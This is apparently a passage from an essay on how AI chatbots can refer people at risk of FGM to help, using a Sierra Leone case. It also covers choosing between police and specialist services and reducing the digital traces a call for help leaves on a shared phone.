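The specialist's opening hours can help an assistant decide whether to suggest the police or the specialist first. If the harm could happen before the specialist next opens, the police should come first. For example, a woman who asks for help on Friday evening and has a flight on Sunday can't wait for Tahirih to open on Monday, but she could if the flight were three weeks away. This rule assumes that the local police will protect her, so it doesn't work in a country where officers return women to their families.

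### A mother in Sierra Leone who wants to protect her daughter

A mother in Makeni writes that her husband's family wants to take her six-year-old daughter to be initiated into Bondo during the school holidays. A chatbot trained mostly on British and American pages might reply:

> FGM is illegal and a serious form of child abuse. You can report your relatives to the police, who can arrest them. You can also call the NSPCC's FGM helpline for free, confidential advice.

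The NSPCC works in Britain, and Sierra Leone has no specific ban on FGC. If she threatens her mother-in-law with a law that doesn't exist, she may lose the argument and reveal her plans.

> If someone is holding your daughter or coming to take her, call the police on 900 (checked April 2026). Say that people are taking a child by force and are going to injure her, because Sierra Leone has no law that specifically bans cutting. If you have more time, call the Rainbo Initiative free on 599 (checked June 2026). It supports survivors of sexual and gender-based violence and makes safety plans. It's unclear when the line is open or whether it can help before a cutting, so first ask, "Can you help me stop this?" and "Who will you tell?" If Rainbo can't help, ask which local group can. Meanwhile, try not to leave your daughter alone with anyone who wants her cut. When might they take her? Has anyone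 threatened you too?

The last question matters because the mother may be in danger even if she has already undergone FGC. Premier Media's *FGM* describes Lucy Kamara, a mother of two who had been cut years earlier. After she quarrelled with an elderly neighbour, women forcibly initiated her again as a punishment. A local organisation complained to the police but was unhappy with how slowly they investigated.

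The police can still be worth calling. Kadijatu Balaima Allieu, who won the regional court case against Sierra Leone, told Migrant Women Press that police and activists had rescued her from the house where the women were holding her. The investigation that followed failed, but the rescue matters more to a mother who needs someone to get her daughter out of a building tonight.

One argument for leaving Rainbo out is that its directory listing doesn't mention FGC. A mother who uses her only private hour to call the wrong line might have done better to take her daughter to a cousin in another town. Some mothers do leave. Sesay's *Suadu Sumah Shares Emotional Story of Pain, Survival and Defiance Against FGM* describes a survivor who met a reporter by chance while fleeing danger and trying to protect her four-year-old daughter from being cut.

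But if the chatbot says only that it can't confirm a suitable service, she has to search for one herself, and she is likely to find the same listing without the warning. Rainbo's staff make safety plans and may know whom to call in Makeni. When a service's number is confirmed but it's unclear whether the service covers the caller's case, the best compromise is to name it and give her a question to ask that will quickly establish whether it does. An assistant should never offer a number that it can't confirm, so it should tell someone in Mali that it has no confirmed number to give.

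Campaign groups are a possible next step. *Rights Groups Demand Urgent Ban on FGM* (Kanu, 2026) names three that called for a law banning FGM in February: Amnesty International Sierra Leone, the Advocacy Movement Network and the Children's Forum Network. They may know who takes individual cases, but the assistant shouldn't present them as emergency services.

### The traces a referral leaves

Even a good answer can put someone in danger if her brother finds it on her phone. Prakash and colleagues noted 27 times that chatbots' replies about abusive partners left out advice on deleting or checking search results.

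| Trace | Who might see it | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Anyone who opens the phone or uses the same account | A private account; deleting the conversation and anything the chatbot has saved to memory |
| Shared email, browser or cloud account | Relatives signed in on another device | A new email account, opened on a school or library computer |
| Call log | Anyone who picks up the phone | Deleting that call, or using a friend's phone |
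| Phone bill | Whoever pays it | A freephone number that bills don't show, or a phone outside the family plan |
| Returned call or message | Whoever answers or reads it | A safe time to ring and an agreed code word |

Each way of hiding a call for help has limits. A call to Karma Nirvana still appears in the phone's call history. When the charity rings back, its number is withheld, but a suspicious father may still want to know who called. Tahirih advises against using phones on a family plan and suggests a secret prepaid phone, but if relatives find it in a search, it may be harder to explain than one call.

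Deleting everything can also attract attention. If someone regularly checks her phone, they will notice an empty history, so it is usually safer to remove only the conversation and the call. She should keep any threatening messages from her relatives, because a court may need them as evidence. If it isn't safe to leave them on her phone, she can send copies to a friend her family doesn't know, then delete the messages that show she sent them.
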